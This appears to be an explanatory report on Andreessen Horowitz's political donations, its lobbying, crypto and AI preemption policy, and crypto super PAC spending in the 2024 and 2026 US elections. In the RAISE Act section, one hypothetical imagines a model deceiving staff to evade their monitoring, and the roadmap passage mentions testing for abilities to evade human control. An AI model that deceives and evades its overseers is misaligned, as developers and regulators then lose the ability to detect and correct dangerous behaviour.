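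This was in line with what the firm's leaders had been saying for months. Dixon said at a conference in May 2024 that the firm would be involved in policy "for many years" and called this "the new normal", according to Cryptonewz (2024). The founders wrote in the "Little Tech" essay, "We are in this for the long haul." They argued that start-ups had suffered because, unlike big companies, they did not show up in Washington. If so, one successful election would not be enough, since the big companies would still be in Washington afterwards.

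After Trump won, Andreessen became an informal adviser. In December he said in an interview that he had spent "maybe half my time" since the election at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Pringle (2024) reported in *Marc Andreessen says half of his time goes to helping Trump* that he was advising on technology, business and the economy and helping to find staff for the new administration. He said he was not at the centre of decisions and was staying out of foreign policy, abortion and guns. Fortune (2024) reported that he thought the country was going through its first deep political realignment since the 1960s. He also said he had lost dinner invitations in Silicon Valley because he supported Trump.

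The gifts to MAGA Inc. followed in 2025 and March 2026. Follow the Crypto, a website that tracks the crypto industry's political money, had recorded $6 million in gifts in its data up to spring 2026. The Times counted $12 million in May, so about half the money probably came in March.

### From crypto to AI

Crypto donors had seen several opponents lose in 2024. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat who lost her primary for a California Senate seat, and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who led the Senate Banking Committee. Those results do not prove that the money decided either race, but Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that Silicon Valley political consultants thought that Andreessen's effort had "basically worked" and that he was now trying it again. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected*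 (2026) also described the AI donors as drawing on crypto's success.

In 2025 the firm supported a ten-year ban on new state AI laws. The House included the ban in a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it after objections from both parties. That gave the firm a reason to move quickly, and in August, less than two months later, it launched Leading the Future with Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon* that the group would start work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, wrote that without the right policies "we risk ceding the future of AI".

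The new network copied much of Fairshake's design. It would support friendly candidates in both parties, oppose unfriendly ones and combine super PACs with nonprofits that campaign on issues. Moore (2025) noted in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* that the network would also grade candidates on scorecards, as a Coinbase-backed group had done for crypto. Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders, was already Fairshake's spokesman and had worked for the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer. The other, Zac Moffatt, ran a Republican consulting firm.

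A separate network for AI made sense because Coinbase and Ripple, the other main donors to Fairshake, had little reason to pay for a fight over state AI laws, and Brockman and other AI donors had little reason to pay for crypto advertisements. The firm could also like a candidate's position on crypto but not on AI, or the reverse.

Ron Conway, an investor and major Democratic donor, backed the second network, Leading the Future, a year after falling out with the first, Fairshake. He had given Fairshake $500,000 but broke with it in August 2024, when it bought $12 million of advertisements for Brown's Republican opponent. Conway was then about to meet Schumer to seek help with a crypto bill, and he sent an angry email to the a16z founders and other crypto donors.

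The network advertised $100 million at its launch, but Bloomberg Government found that it had raised only $50.8 million by the end of 2025. The launch figure probably included pledges, or money for its nonprofit arm. The founders had supplied about half of the money raised. The firm was also funding a second national campaign, through Fairshake. White, whose newsletter follows crypto money in politics, counted $24 million from the firm to Fairshake in the 2026 cycle, which added to the money Fairshake had left from 2024.

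Andreessen has since backed a third kind of campaign, in favour of data centres. In September 2026 Moore reported that a dark-money group supported by Andreessen and Brockman had $50 million to spend on this, starting in three battleground states.

### Lobbying in Washington

The firm hired lobbyists before it budgeted for elections. By December 2022, soon after FTX collapsed, it had hired McCune and Brian Quintenz, a former member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, one of the two agencies competing to regulate crypto. The firm's crypto fund had lost 40 percent of its value in the first half of that year, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2022).

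McCune worked in the House from 2013 to 2022, first for a congressman and then for three committees, according to the lobbying record in ProPublica's *Lobbying by AH Capital Management, L.L.C. (d/b/a Andreessen Horowitz)*. The last was the Financial Services Committee, which handles much of the House's work on crypto.

a16z's spending on lobbying rose from $950,000 in 2023 to $1.7 million in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). OpenAI also spent $1.7 million in 2024, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, spent $10.2 million while fighting a law that threatened to ban the app. a16z's lobbying budget was ordinary by these standards, but the firm and its founders gave about 37 times as much to political groups in the 2024 cycle as the firm spent on lobbying that year.

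The budget is a poor guide to the firm's access under Trump. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reported that senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides regularly called the firm before anyone else outside government when they considered moves on AI. They usually spoke to McCune. A single unnamed former White House official went further and told Bloomberg that McCune had a veto over AI proposals, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence in government.

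### Nonpartisan or Republican-leaning?

Most of the money fits Horowitz's description of the firm as nonpartisan, one-issue voters. Fairshake and Leading the Future, which both support candidates from either party, received 84 percent of the $115.5 million. The firm also pledged over $23 million for the 2026 midterms before it knew who would win the presidency. Even if these networks spent more on Republicans, that would not prove the firm prefers the party, because Republicans had championed crypto more than Democrats had.

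The money for openly partisan groups is evidence against that description, and it has shifted to the right. The LittleSis list appears to run until about early 2025, since it includes the November 2024 gift to Fairshake but no money for MAGA Inc. or Leading the Future. Its larger partisan entries total roughly $5.6 million for Republican groups and $3.8 million for Democratic ones. The Democratic money included $2.5 million from Horowitz to Black PAC, which mobilises Black voters, and $1 million from the two founders to the main super PAC for Senate Democrats. In the 2026 cycle, OpenSecrets counted about $13.8 million for right-leaning groups and $0.1 million for left-leaning ones.

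MAGA Inc. received most of that Republican money. Another $1.75 million went to the Senate Leadership Fund, according to Follow the Crypto. Neither group chooses candidates by their views on technology. The Senate Leadership Fund works to elect Republicans, even against Democrats who have voted for crypto bills. These gifts are hard to reconcile with Horowitz's promise in December 2023 that "every penny" would help like-minded candidates or oppose hostile ones.

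The firm's partisan gifts may have been meant more to gain access to those in power than to support a party. Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress from January 2025, so a donor who wanted to please the people in charge would have given to the same groups. Trump cannot run for president again, so a gift to his super PAC makes more sense as a way to stay on good terms with him than as a way to win him another election. If access is the main motive, some of the large partisan gifts should shift to Democrats when they hold power.

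Smaller gifts already go to both parties. Follow the Crypto, which also counts gifts from the firm's partners and employees, recorded $188,600 for the Senate Democrats' campaign committee and about $480,000 for its Republican counterpart. The House Democratic leaders Katherine Clark and Pete Aguilar received $21,000 each. The partners often gave together. Over three consecutive days in February 2025, Andreessen, Horowitz and Dixon each gave the $7,000 maximum to John Boozman, the Republican chair of the Senate Agriculture Committee, which shares responsibility for crypto law.

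## What does the firm want from crypto and AI law, and how does it defend its spending?

a16z wants a federal law that lets most crypto tokens trade outside the rules for stocks, and it wants Congress to stop states from regulating how companies build AI models. The firm has invested heavily in both fields. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), the firm's founders belong to a very small group with "a clear interest in determining how AI is regulated". The firm answers that start-ups and the country share that interest.

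### Is a crypto token a security or a commodity?

The crypto dispute is mostly about which federal agency has authority over crypto. The SEC regulates securities, such as shares and bonds. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and similar contracts on commodities such as wheat and oil. A crypto token is a digital unit recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Congress wrote the main laws that both agencies enforce long before tokens existed.

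Courts decide whether a deal is a security using a test from *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.*, a 1946 Supreme Court case. A deal is a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the work of others. If a start-up sells tokens to pay for building a network, and buyers hope the finished network will make their tokens worth more, that sale looks like a security. Ten years later, the network may run without the start-up. Someone who buys the same token then isn't relying on anyone in particular to make it more valuable, so that sale may not meet the test.

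In 2023 a federal judge held that Ripple's direct sales of the XRP token to institutions broke securities law, but that its sales on exchanges did not, because buyers there could not know whose tokens they were getting.

Anyone selling a security must register the sale with the SEC and publish detailed accounts unless an exemption applies, and platforms where it trades must also register. The CFTC can punish fraud in the ordinary buying and selling of a commodity, but it does not license the platforms where this happens. So unless Congress gives the CFTC more power, a token that counts as a commodity gets much lighter federal supervision than one that counts as a security.

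Horowitz wrote in 2023 that crypto needed "clear regulation to eliminate bad actors". In the "Little Tech" essay, Andreessen and Horowitz complained that agencies were using "brute force investigations" against the blockchain industry and pressing banks to drop start-ups they disliked. The SEC has changed course under Trump, but the next president can appoint a different chair. The firm's funds run for 10 to 20 years, according to a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, so each will span at least two presidential elections, and a statute would protect its investments for longer than a friendly regulator can.

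### The GENIUS Act and the Clarity Act

The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, covers stablecoins, tokens meant to stay worth one dollar. An issuer must hold a dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of coins, and publish a monthly breakdown of those reserves. If the issuer goes bankrupt, coin holders have a priority claim. Issuers may not pay interest on the coins. Under the act, approved stablecoins are neither securities nor commodities, so the older dispute over which of the two tokens are no longer applies to them.

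The Clarity Act deals with most other tokens. The version the House passed in July 2025 classifies a token as a "digital commodity" if its value comes from the use of its blockchain. Exchanges that trade such tokens would have to register with the CFTC and keep customers' assets separate from their own. A start-up could sell new tokens without full SEC registration if it stayed under a fundraising cap and published information about the project. Exchanges would therefore face more federal rules than commodity platforms do now, but fewer than if the tokens were securities.

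Coinbase stands to gain from both measures. The SEC's 2023 lawsuit against the exchange rested on the claim that at least 13 of the tokens it listed were securities. Under the Clarity Act, Coinbase could trade such tokens under CFTC supervision, and a future SEC chair would find it much harder to revive the case. Coinbase also shares the interest earned on the reserves behind USDC, Circle's large stablecoin. At an interest rate of 4 percent, every extra $10 billion of reserves earns $400 million a year, so Coinbase benefits from a law that makes people more willing to hold stablecoins.

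Other holdings depend on the same definitions. The firm's crypto arm also backs OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, according to Fortune (2024). The 13 tokens in the SEC's complaint included Solana, Near and Internet Computer, and a16z had helped finance all three projects. In the 2024 podcast quoted in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (Masnick, 2026), the founders described the firm as the largest crypto investor in the world.

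The House bill also affects when such an investor can sell. It limits sales by insiders until a blockchain is "mature", which requires, among other things, that no person or group holds 20 percent or more of the tokens. A fund that holds tokens can sell them as soon as the law and its contracts allow, without waiting for a stock listing or a takeover, so the definition of "mature" could bring its profits forward or delay them by years.

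### How federal law can override state AI laws

On AI, the firm mainly wants federal law to preempt state law, which is possible because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. In a16z's *Preemption, Explained*, the appellate lawyer Allon Kedem described how this works. Congress can forbid certain state laws outright. Even if it doesn't, a state law gives way if nobody could obey both it and a federal law, if it undermines the federal law's purpose, or if federal rules cover the subject so completely that they leave no room for state law.

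Congress can displace state laws on a subject without regulating that subject itself. Kedem's example was Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. It blocks some injury claims under state law although it is not an injury law. Congress could therefore override state AI safety laws without passing a safety law of its own, but that is harder politically. After the Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, a consensus formed that preemption must come with a national framework, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026).

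*Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts that Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to push for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The Revolving Door Project cited Bloomberg reporting that a16z had influenced the order's contents. Andreessen had written a month earlier that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer", and the firm published its roadmap for Congress the week after the order. Meanwhile, The Daily Upside reported that nearly 300 state lawmakers had signed a letter, written by a Republican, against curbing state AI laws.

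### "Regulate use, not development"

The firm wants the law to punish people who use AI to do harm and to leave model development mostly alone. In a guide to liability, a16z used fraud as its example. A government can prosecute people who commit fraud with an AI tool, or it can require everyone who builds such a tool to assess in advance how fraudsters might misuse it. The firm prefers prosecution because it punishes the wrongdoer, while the assessments cost every builder money and may not prevent any fraud.

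The roadmap applies this idea across nine areas. Existing criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law would cover harm done with AI, and enforcement agencies would get the money and experts to bring cases. Children under 13 would need a parent's consent to use AI services. Companies would have to offer parental controls for users they know to be teenagers, and have procedures for anyone who talks of suicide. A federal office could test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a biological attack or evading human control.

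Developers of powerful base models would also publish a short list of "AI model facts", which the firm compares to a nutrition label. Less powerful models would be exempt, and nobody would have to reveal trade secrets.

Under the firm's proposal, Congress would govern how companies develop models, and states would police how people use them. This would leave states more room than the 2025 ban. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, explained the difference in a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, a conversation with McCune recorded after the White House published its own framework in March 2026. The ban spared only state laws that apply to everyone, such as a general fraud statute, while the firm would also accept a state law aimed specifically at fraud committed with AI.

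The firm has a second option if Congress does not act. Courts already strike down state laws that burden trade between states if the burden is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits. Perault wants judges to have better data on those costs and benefits. He conceded that such data might lead judges to uphold some state laws and strike down others.

The firm strongly opposes licensing and defines it broadly. If a developer had to reach a minimum score on a government safety test before releasing a model, Perault would call that a licence. He has almost the same objection to voluntary certification that protects companies from lawsuits, because a start-up that could not afford the process would have to compete without that protection. He would prefer to have a range of tests that small companies can afford and let customers judge the results.

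### What would change for New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act is the kind of law the firm wants Congress to override. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that it be amended, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties apply to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Leading the Future targeted the act's co-author, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress.

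| | RAISE Act, as amended | a16z's roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| What developers publish | A plan for managing catastrophic risks, which they must follow | Who built the model, its release date and the period its data covers, intended uses, languages, terms of use |
| Serious safety incidents | Report to the state within 72 hours | No duty to report |
| Government's role | A new state office oversees large developers | A federal office could test for dangerous abilities |
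| Penalties | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Existing law punishes harmful use |

Suppose a large developer finds that one of its models has deceived staff to evade their monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, but nobody has been hurt. Under the New York law, the company would have three days to tell the state. If Congress overrode that law and adopted the roadmap, the company could keep the discovery to itself. New York could still prosecute a person who later used the model for a crime, and victims could still sue.

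Preempting New York's law would matter well beyond the state, because a company is unlikely to build a separate model for one state. a16z itself warns that a single large state could end up setting the rules for the whole country, and it sees this as a reason to override the law. A supporter of the law would see that reach as a benefit until Congress sets its own rules.

The outcome would be different under the Great American AI Act, a draft bill released in June 2026 by Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan. It would bar states from regulating the development of models for three years, but it contains federal measures against catastrophic risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Large developers would thus trade state safety rules for federal ones. In *Congress Should Do Something*,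 Bullock (2026) called it the best federal safety framework for advanced AI proposed so far, but said it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides too many state laws.

### The firm's case for spending

Neither Engadget nor Latin Times quoted a reply from a16z or McCune when covering the May 2026 Times report. But the firm had already made a serious case for itself in essays and interviews.

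The firm's defense of its spending begins with the claim that bad rules can kill an industry. Horowitz cites nuclear power, where he blames "misguided and politicized regulation" for stifling the industry and making climate change worse. He contrasts it with the internet in the 1990s, when he says good rules protected consumers and let companies grow. Voters can easily overlook the damage from bad rules because they never see the power stations that weren't built or the medicines that weren't developed. Horowitz fears that outdated rules in biology will harm far more people than they save.

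The founders also argue that large companies can live with heavy regulation and may even welcome it. In the "Little Tech" essay they described how a successful company "pull[s] the rope ladder up" by helping to write rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Start-ups rarely have lobbyists to object. Perault said he and McCune find it overwhelming to track state bills, of which there were about 1,500 in the 2026 sessions. He said they once warned portfolio companies about a bill that would have nearly shut down one of them, and that company had not known the bill existed. He named neither the company nor the state, so outsiders cannot check the story.

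Lobbying alone might not fix this. *The Precautionary Empire* (McCune, 2025) describes a senator who praised entrepreneurs at a hearing and, later that week, proposed a bill that McCune thought would make it impossible for them to compete. If politicians can praise start-ups and vote against them without consequences, an election fund gives them a reason to be consistent. The firm also sees itself as answering an organised opponent. Fortune (2025) reported that when Leading the Future launched, its leaders spoke of "a vast force" trying to slow AI down and called their network the "counterforce".

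The firm's last argument is about China. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, told the White House that start-ups were important to keeping America competitive. McCune later went further, saying that the United States would lose the AI race to China without a federal standard. Other AI donors say much the same. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, summed up the industry's view as a fear that 50 sets of rules would slow development and give China an edge.

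If all of this is right, the firm is spending a small amount to avoid a large loss, and most of the benefit goes to people who have never heard of a16z.

The nuclear example supports only part of that. American utilities stopped ordering reactors for about three decades after 1978, and tighter safety rules raised costs. But electricity demand was also growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made large projects expensive. Publishing a safety plan, as the RAISE Act requires, is also a much smaller burden than redesigning a half-built reactor, so the comparison better fits a licensing system for AI.

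In its China argument, the firm conflates uniform rules with light ones. Fifty conflicting laws could well slow companies down, but a strict federal law would solve that problem as completely as a lenient one. To justify light rules, the firm has to show that the rules themselves do more harm than good. The number of bills doesn't show this, because most never pass. Perault estimates that states enacted around 200 of the more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in 2025.

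### How little is "Little Tech"?

a16z's size makes it an unlikely advocate for small technology companies. Masnick thought its "Little Tech" slogan had never been convincing, since Andreessen has sat for years on the board of Meta, one of the largest technology companies in the world. The Revolving Door Project's *Oligarchs and the Trump Admin* lists OpenAI among the firm's investments. In 2024 a16z published a joint statement on AI policy with Microsoft, in which a16z advocated for start-ups while Microsoft promised investments that "only a Big Tech company" could make.

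The firm can reply that nearly all the companies it funds start small, and that it earns most when a newcomer overtakes an established company. In the roadmap it adds that its long-lived funds need healthy markets, so a boom built on unsafe products would hurt its own investors. Several of its proposals would favour small companies over large ones. For example, it wants a national institute to give start-ups access to computing power and data, and big companies to pay the energy costs of their own data centres. Its fear of licensing is also reasonable, because big companies could shape the tests.

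The slogan fits worst on state AI regulation, the issue where the firm has pushed hardest. The RAISE Act's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they would not apply to a typical start-up. OpenAI, which also supported the ten-year ban on state AI laws, is far above that threshold. A law that exempts small developers gives them an advantage over large ones, contrary to McCune's argument that safety reports favour "the people with the most lawyers". The firm could still object that lawmakers may lower the threshold later, or that a start-up may grow past it. Those are arguments for fixing the threshold in law, which would not require Congress to remove the largest companies' duties.

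The argument is stronger against other state proposals. Perault described an early draft of a Tennessee bill that would have made it a felony on the level of murder to use AI for work that requires a professional licence. A law like that could ruin a small company in medicine or law. But it would regulate how people use AI, which the firm says states should still be able to do, so preempting state rules on AI development would not necessarily block it.

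Some critics think the firm really fears consumer protection. A piece in Tech Policy Press argued that the "Little Tech" agenda opposes a Federal Trade Commission strong enough to stop outright fraud because such an agency could hurt the firm's portfolio. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) presented a survey by the watchdog The Midas Project of 18 of the firm's most notorious investments, including AI companion apps linked to suicide and a site that hosted thousands of deepfake models.

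The roadmap does not fit that accusation very well, since in it the firm asks for better-funded enforcement by the same commission and for safeguards for children. If the firm means what it says, it wants a system in which the companies on Johnston's list would face prosecution. It has been less supportive of particular bills. McCune said that lawmakers were using children's safety bills as "a shell" for broad bans on AI, and the firm opposes keeping under-18s off chatbots.

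### Does a thin federal standard differ from no regulation?

Under the firm's plan, using AI for fraud or discrimination would stay illegal, and states could pass new laws against these uses. The plan would place almost no requirements on developers building models. A developer could meet the whole disclosure duty in a page, without saying whether it had tested the model for danger or what it had found.

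McCune replied that longer reports may not protect anyone. He asked whether frameworks like California's safety law, which resembles New York's, are "actually keeping people safe". He also denied that the firm wants to eliminate state power, saying that AI companies should answer to both federal and state rules, as banks and energy companies do. The comparison supports his position on how to divide power, but not on how much the rules should demand, because federal banking law imposes many duties before anyone is harmed, such as holding enough capital and submitting to inspections.

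The disagreement is over whether punishment after the fact is enough. It often is for fraud, because a court can order repayment and the threat of prison deters others. It would not be enough for a biological attack that killed thousands of people, and the developer might be unable to pay for the damage. The firm accepts that this kind of risk deserves attention, so the roadmap suggests federal testing. But the plan gives the testers no power to delay a dangerous model, and Perault's broad definition of licensing would rule out most ways of giving them that power.

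On cyberattacks, the roadmap goes further and argues that AI adds no net risk because it strengthens attackers and defenders alike. That doesn't follow, because attackers with the same tools as defenders still gain if they find weaknesses faster than hospitals and water companies can repair them. Four months after the firm published the roadmap's argument, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber abilities. Bullock described a remarkable shift afterwards among Trump officials who had spent months dismissing such dangers.

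Democrats who spoke to McCune wanted any federal law to include a safety framework like California's, but Perault said the firm would strongly oppose such a framework. Jung had argued before the election that preemption would need support from both parties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and the House in the new Congress. The firm can therefore no longer get a federal standard without them.

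## How did the crypto super PACs use their money, and did their candidates win?

Crypto super PACs spent $170.5 million on the 2026 congressional elections. Most of the candidates they supported won, but about half of the money went to campaigns that lost. The largest loss was in Ohio, where they spent over $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won.

All crypto super PACs together spent $170.5 million, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). Fairshake spent $154.5 million of that, according to Citation Needed's *FairShake*. Smaller groups with other backers spent the remaining $16 million, including the Digital Freedom Fund, which belongs to the Winklevoss twins, and the Fellowship PAC, which gets almost all its money from the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald.

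Most of the figures below come from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker that Molly White runs alongside the newsletter Citation Needed. It uses FEC filings and leaves out state elections and most dark money, according to Citation Needed's *Frequently asked questions*. White openly criticizes the crypto industry, but anyone can check the filings, and Reuters reported similar sums for the largest races.

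### Who paid for Fairshake

Fairshake and its two arms raised $147.1 million for the 2026 cycle, by the tracker's count. Coinbase gave $64.3 million (44 percent), Ripple $48.5 million (33 percent) and a16z $24 million (16 percent). Everyone else gave about 7 percent. The total excludes a16z's November 2024 gift. Including it would raise the firm's share to about 28 percent.

The Coinbase figure is higher than AFP's count of close to $57 million. Coinbase gave part of its money in cryptocurrency, including $23 million in bitcoin in December 2024, and federal filings sometimes list such gifts two or three times. White tries to remove the duplicates, but AFP may have handled them differently.

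Donors gave nearly all the money to the lead committee, but its Republican and Democratic arms did nearly all the spending. Defend American Jobs, the Republican arm, spent $104.9 million but received only $8.3 million directly from donors. Protect Progress, the Democratic arm, spent $30.2 million and received $350,000 directly from donors.

### How the method works

Fairshake starts by building a large, public reserve. It and its affiliates entered the 2024 election year with over $85 million, more than the super PACs of the National Rifle Association and the gun-control group Everytown had raised combined, Fortune (2024) reported. By July 2025, sixteen months before the midterms, it had $141 million in cash, according to an Associated Press story in The Land. That was more than it had spent in the whole 2024 cycle.

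Fairshake's reserve can affect politicians before the network spends any of it. Its $141 million could pay for fourteen attacks costing $10 million each, and because no member of Congress could know in advance who the targets would be, many more than fourteen had a reason to be careful. Axios' *How Fairshake has shaken out so far* (2024) described the hope that politicians "might think twice" before making villains of the industry's founders.

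The threat is credible only if the network sometimes carries it out. Fairshake did so in early 2024, when it spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who then lost California's Senate primary. It did not spend on any of her rivals, but Adam Schiff, who won the seat, was the likely beneficiary, according to Citation Needed's *Spending by all committees*. The network also spent $2.1 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York and $1.4 million against Representative Cori Bush of Missouri, and both lost their Democratic primaries.

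A former Coinbase employee told Charles Duhigg of The New Yorker that Fairshake had almost no interest in explaining crypto and was about "hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection", according to Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024). Another person familiar with the network told Duhigg that it would help politicians who favoured crypto, but "if you are anti we will tear you apart". The Nerd Reich's *Crypto's strategy of lies and terror*, a hostile commentary, quotes that remark.

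The largest attack of 2024 was on Sherrod Brown in Ohio, who wanted stricter rules for crypto and faced the Republican Bernie Moreno. Defend American Jobs spent $40.1 million on the race, nearly all of it on advertisements between 13 August and 12 September, according to Sludge (2024). Federal records list this money as support for Moreno, so a search for spending "against Brown" would miss it. Brown lost, and Fairshake took credit almost immediately.

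Fairshake also rewards its allies, usually with much smaller sums. In October 2026 it announced support for 32 House incumbents, all but four of them in safe seats, according to White (2026), in *Issue 111*. They included French Hill, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee. White calls this "back the winners" and thinks it is meant to repay loyalty and raise the network's win rate. Members in safe seats don't need the help, but they and their colleagues can still see that voting for the industry brings money.

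The ads rarely mention crypto. White reported that Fairshake's campaign against Porter attacked her over three contributions from company executives, worth $5,400 in total. Fortune (2024) found that the industry's super PACs avoided the subject altogether in crucial battleground races that year. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* described the same practice in August 2026, after the industry had spent tens of millions of dollars on a "pro-crypto Congress".

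Running advertisements about other issues makes sense if few people choose a candidate because of crypto. An advertisement about jobs or corruption can win more votes, and the candidate still knows who paid for it. But a victory won this way doesn't show what voters think of crypto. Fairshake claimed a mandate on crypto when it cited its 2024 results as proof that "the voters last year were clear", although its advertisements had mostly left the issue out.

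### The reputation from 2024

Crypto super PACs spent about $133 million in the 2024 cycle. As of 8 November, three days after the election, the candidates backed by their biggest committees had won all 48 of their decided races, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto's $135 Million Campaign Is Undefeated in 48 Races So Far* (2024). Eight races were still undecided.

The perfect record ended when five House candidates with at least $1 million each in crypto support lost in November. Citation Needed's *Elections*, the tracker's list of 2024 results, shows losses for Michelle Steel, Yadira Caraveo, Mary Peltola, Lori Chavez-DeRemer and Mike Garcia. If those were the only losses among the eight open races, the final record was 51 of 56, or 91 percent, which matches the rate Fairshake later claimed. The count excludes primaries such as the one in Virginia's 10th District, where crypto groups spent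 nearly $4 million on a candidate who lost.

Many of the winners were already likely to win. White found that 82 percent of the candidates endorsed by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, had at least a 75 percent chance of winning before the election. But crypto groups also spent money on some hard races in 2024, including about $10 million each to help the Democrats Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona, who both won their Senate seats. Those two campaigns were the best evidence for Fairshake's claim that it supports crypto's allies in either party.

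### Which party the money helped in 2026

Of the $170.5 million that all crypto PACs spent in 2026, $125.5 million (74 percent) helped Republicans and $45 million (26 percent) helped Democrats. Both figures include ads for a candidate and ads against that candidate's opponents.

| All crypto PACs, 2026 | Supporting candidates | Opposing their opponents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| To help Republicans | $83.9 million | $41.6 million | $125.5 million |
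| To help Democrats | $31.1 million | $13.9 million | $45 million |

Fairshake by itself also favored Republicans. It spent $74.8 million supporting Republicans and $30.5 million supporting Democrats. It spent another $35.7 million opposing Democrats, partly in Democratic primaries, and $13.5 million opposing an independent in Nebraska, but nothing opposing Republicans.

The Senate races in Ohio and Nebraska account for most of the imbalance. Without them, the industry's totals would be about $48 million for Republicans and $45 million for Democrats. The 32 House endorsements were also fairly balanced, with 19 Republicans and 13 Democrats. A defender of Fairshake could say that it opposed Brown because of his record on crypto and would have treated a Republican with the same record the same way.

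The remaining money still did not help the two parties equally, because most of the Democratic share went to primaries. When two Democrats compete in a safe Democratic district, money for one does not help the party win the seat. The largest item in the Democratic $45 million was $10 million spent attacking a Democrat, Juliana Stratton, which White counts as help for her Democratic rivals.

In general elections, crypto PACs spent no more than about $1 million supporting any Democrat. The three they supported at that level, Janelle Bynum, Steven Horsford and Derek Tran, were incumbents in safe or likely seats who had voted for the industry's main bills. Nobody received the kind of help that Slotkin and Gallego had in 2024. Crypto groups also spent $2.4 million supporting Shomari Figures, an Alabama Democrat, in 2024. In 2026 they spent over $200,000 against him in a district redrawn to favour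 Republicans, but he won.

Some Republicans nevertheless thought Fairshake's funders were too close to Democrats. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to White, that Bo Hines, then head of President Trump's crypto council, circulated talking points calling Coinbase and a16z "democratic shills" during the 2025 fight over stablecoins.

### The Ohio rematch

Brown ran again in 2026, in a special election for the seat JD Vance left to become vice president. His opponent was Jon Husted, a Republican whom the governor had appointed to the seat. Husted had supported the GENIUS Act on stablecoins.

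By then Brown had become quieter about crypto. The Washington Examiner's *Crypto PACs still targeting Sherrod Brown even after he softened criticism* described a muted standard answer that left it unclear whether he was still hostile. Crypto groups still attacked him. This gave other critics less reason to soften, although sparing him might have led them to conclude that they could survive Fairshake's attacks and return.

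The Senate then blocked the Clarity Act in September. Within weeks, crypto PACs put $30 million into the campaign against Brown, *Issue 110* reported (White, 2026). This was nearly half of what they eventually spent in Ohio.

Crypto PACs together spent $40 million supporting Husted and $24 million opposing Brown, according to Citation Needed's *Top races influenced by crypto and AI industry super PAC money*. Fairshake accounted for $36.9 million of the spending for Husted and $19.7 million of the spending against Brown. Its $56.6 million total was 37 percent of everything it spent in the cycle. The industry had never spent as much on a single race, and it spent about a fifth as much on its next largest race of 2026.

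Brown won decisively, according to the Reuters report *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026). His defeat in 2024 had been the crypto industry's best-known success, and after that election Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, boasted that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". In 2026 Brown, the industry's most prominent target, regained a Senate seat even though it spent more against him than it had in 2024.

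The $64 million may still have had an effect. Democrats gained seats across the country, and nobody can observe how many votes Brown would have received without the advertisements.

### The other general elections

Fairshake's one clear success in a competitive general election was in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent and former union leader challenging the Republican senator Pete Ricketts. Ricketts kept his seat. Geoff Vetter, a Fairshake spokesman, called the network the biggest spender in the race and said it was proud to have helped the senator "weather the waves of a hard-fought cycle."

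Osborn was an odd target for Fairshake, which says it supports anyone friendly to crypto. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that he had spoken positively about it. But Ricketts sat on the Senate Banking Committee and had voted for the Clarity Act. Fairshake seems to have valued Ricketts's vote and committee seat more than Osborn's positive remarks.

A similar ally in the House, Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, lost despite the network's support. Steil chaired the subcommittee on digital assets, which writes crypto legislation. Crypto groups spent $1.9 million to support him and oppose his Democratic opponent, Mitchell Berman, more than double what they had spent for Steil in 2024. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican whom Fairshake also supported, lost a race that was still too close to call the day after the election.

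Crypto groups other than Fairshake backed losing Senate candidates with smaller sums. They spent $1.4 million to help Ken Paxton in Texas, about $810,000 for Mike Rogers in Michigan and $700,000 for Ashley Hinson in Iowa.

### Better results in primaries

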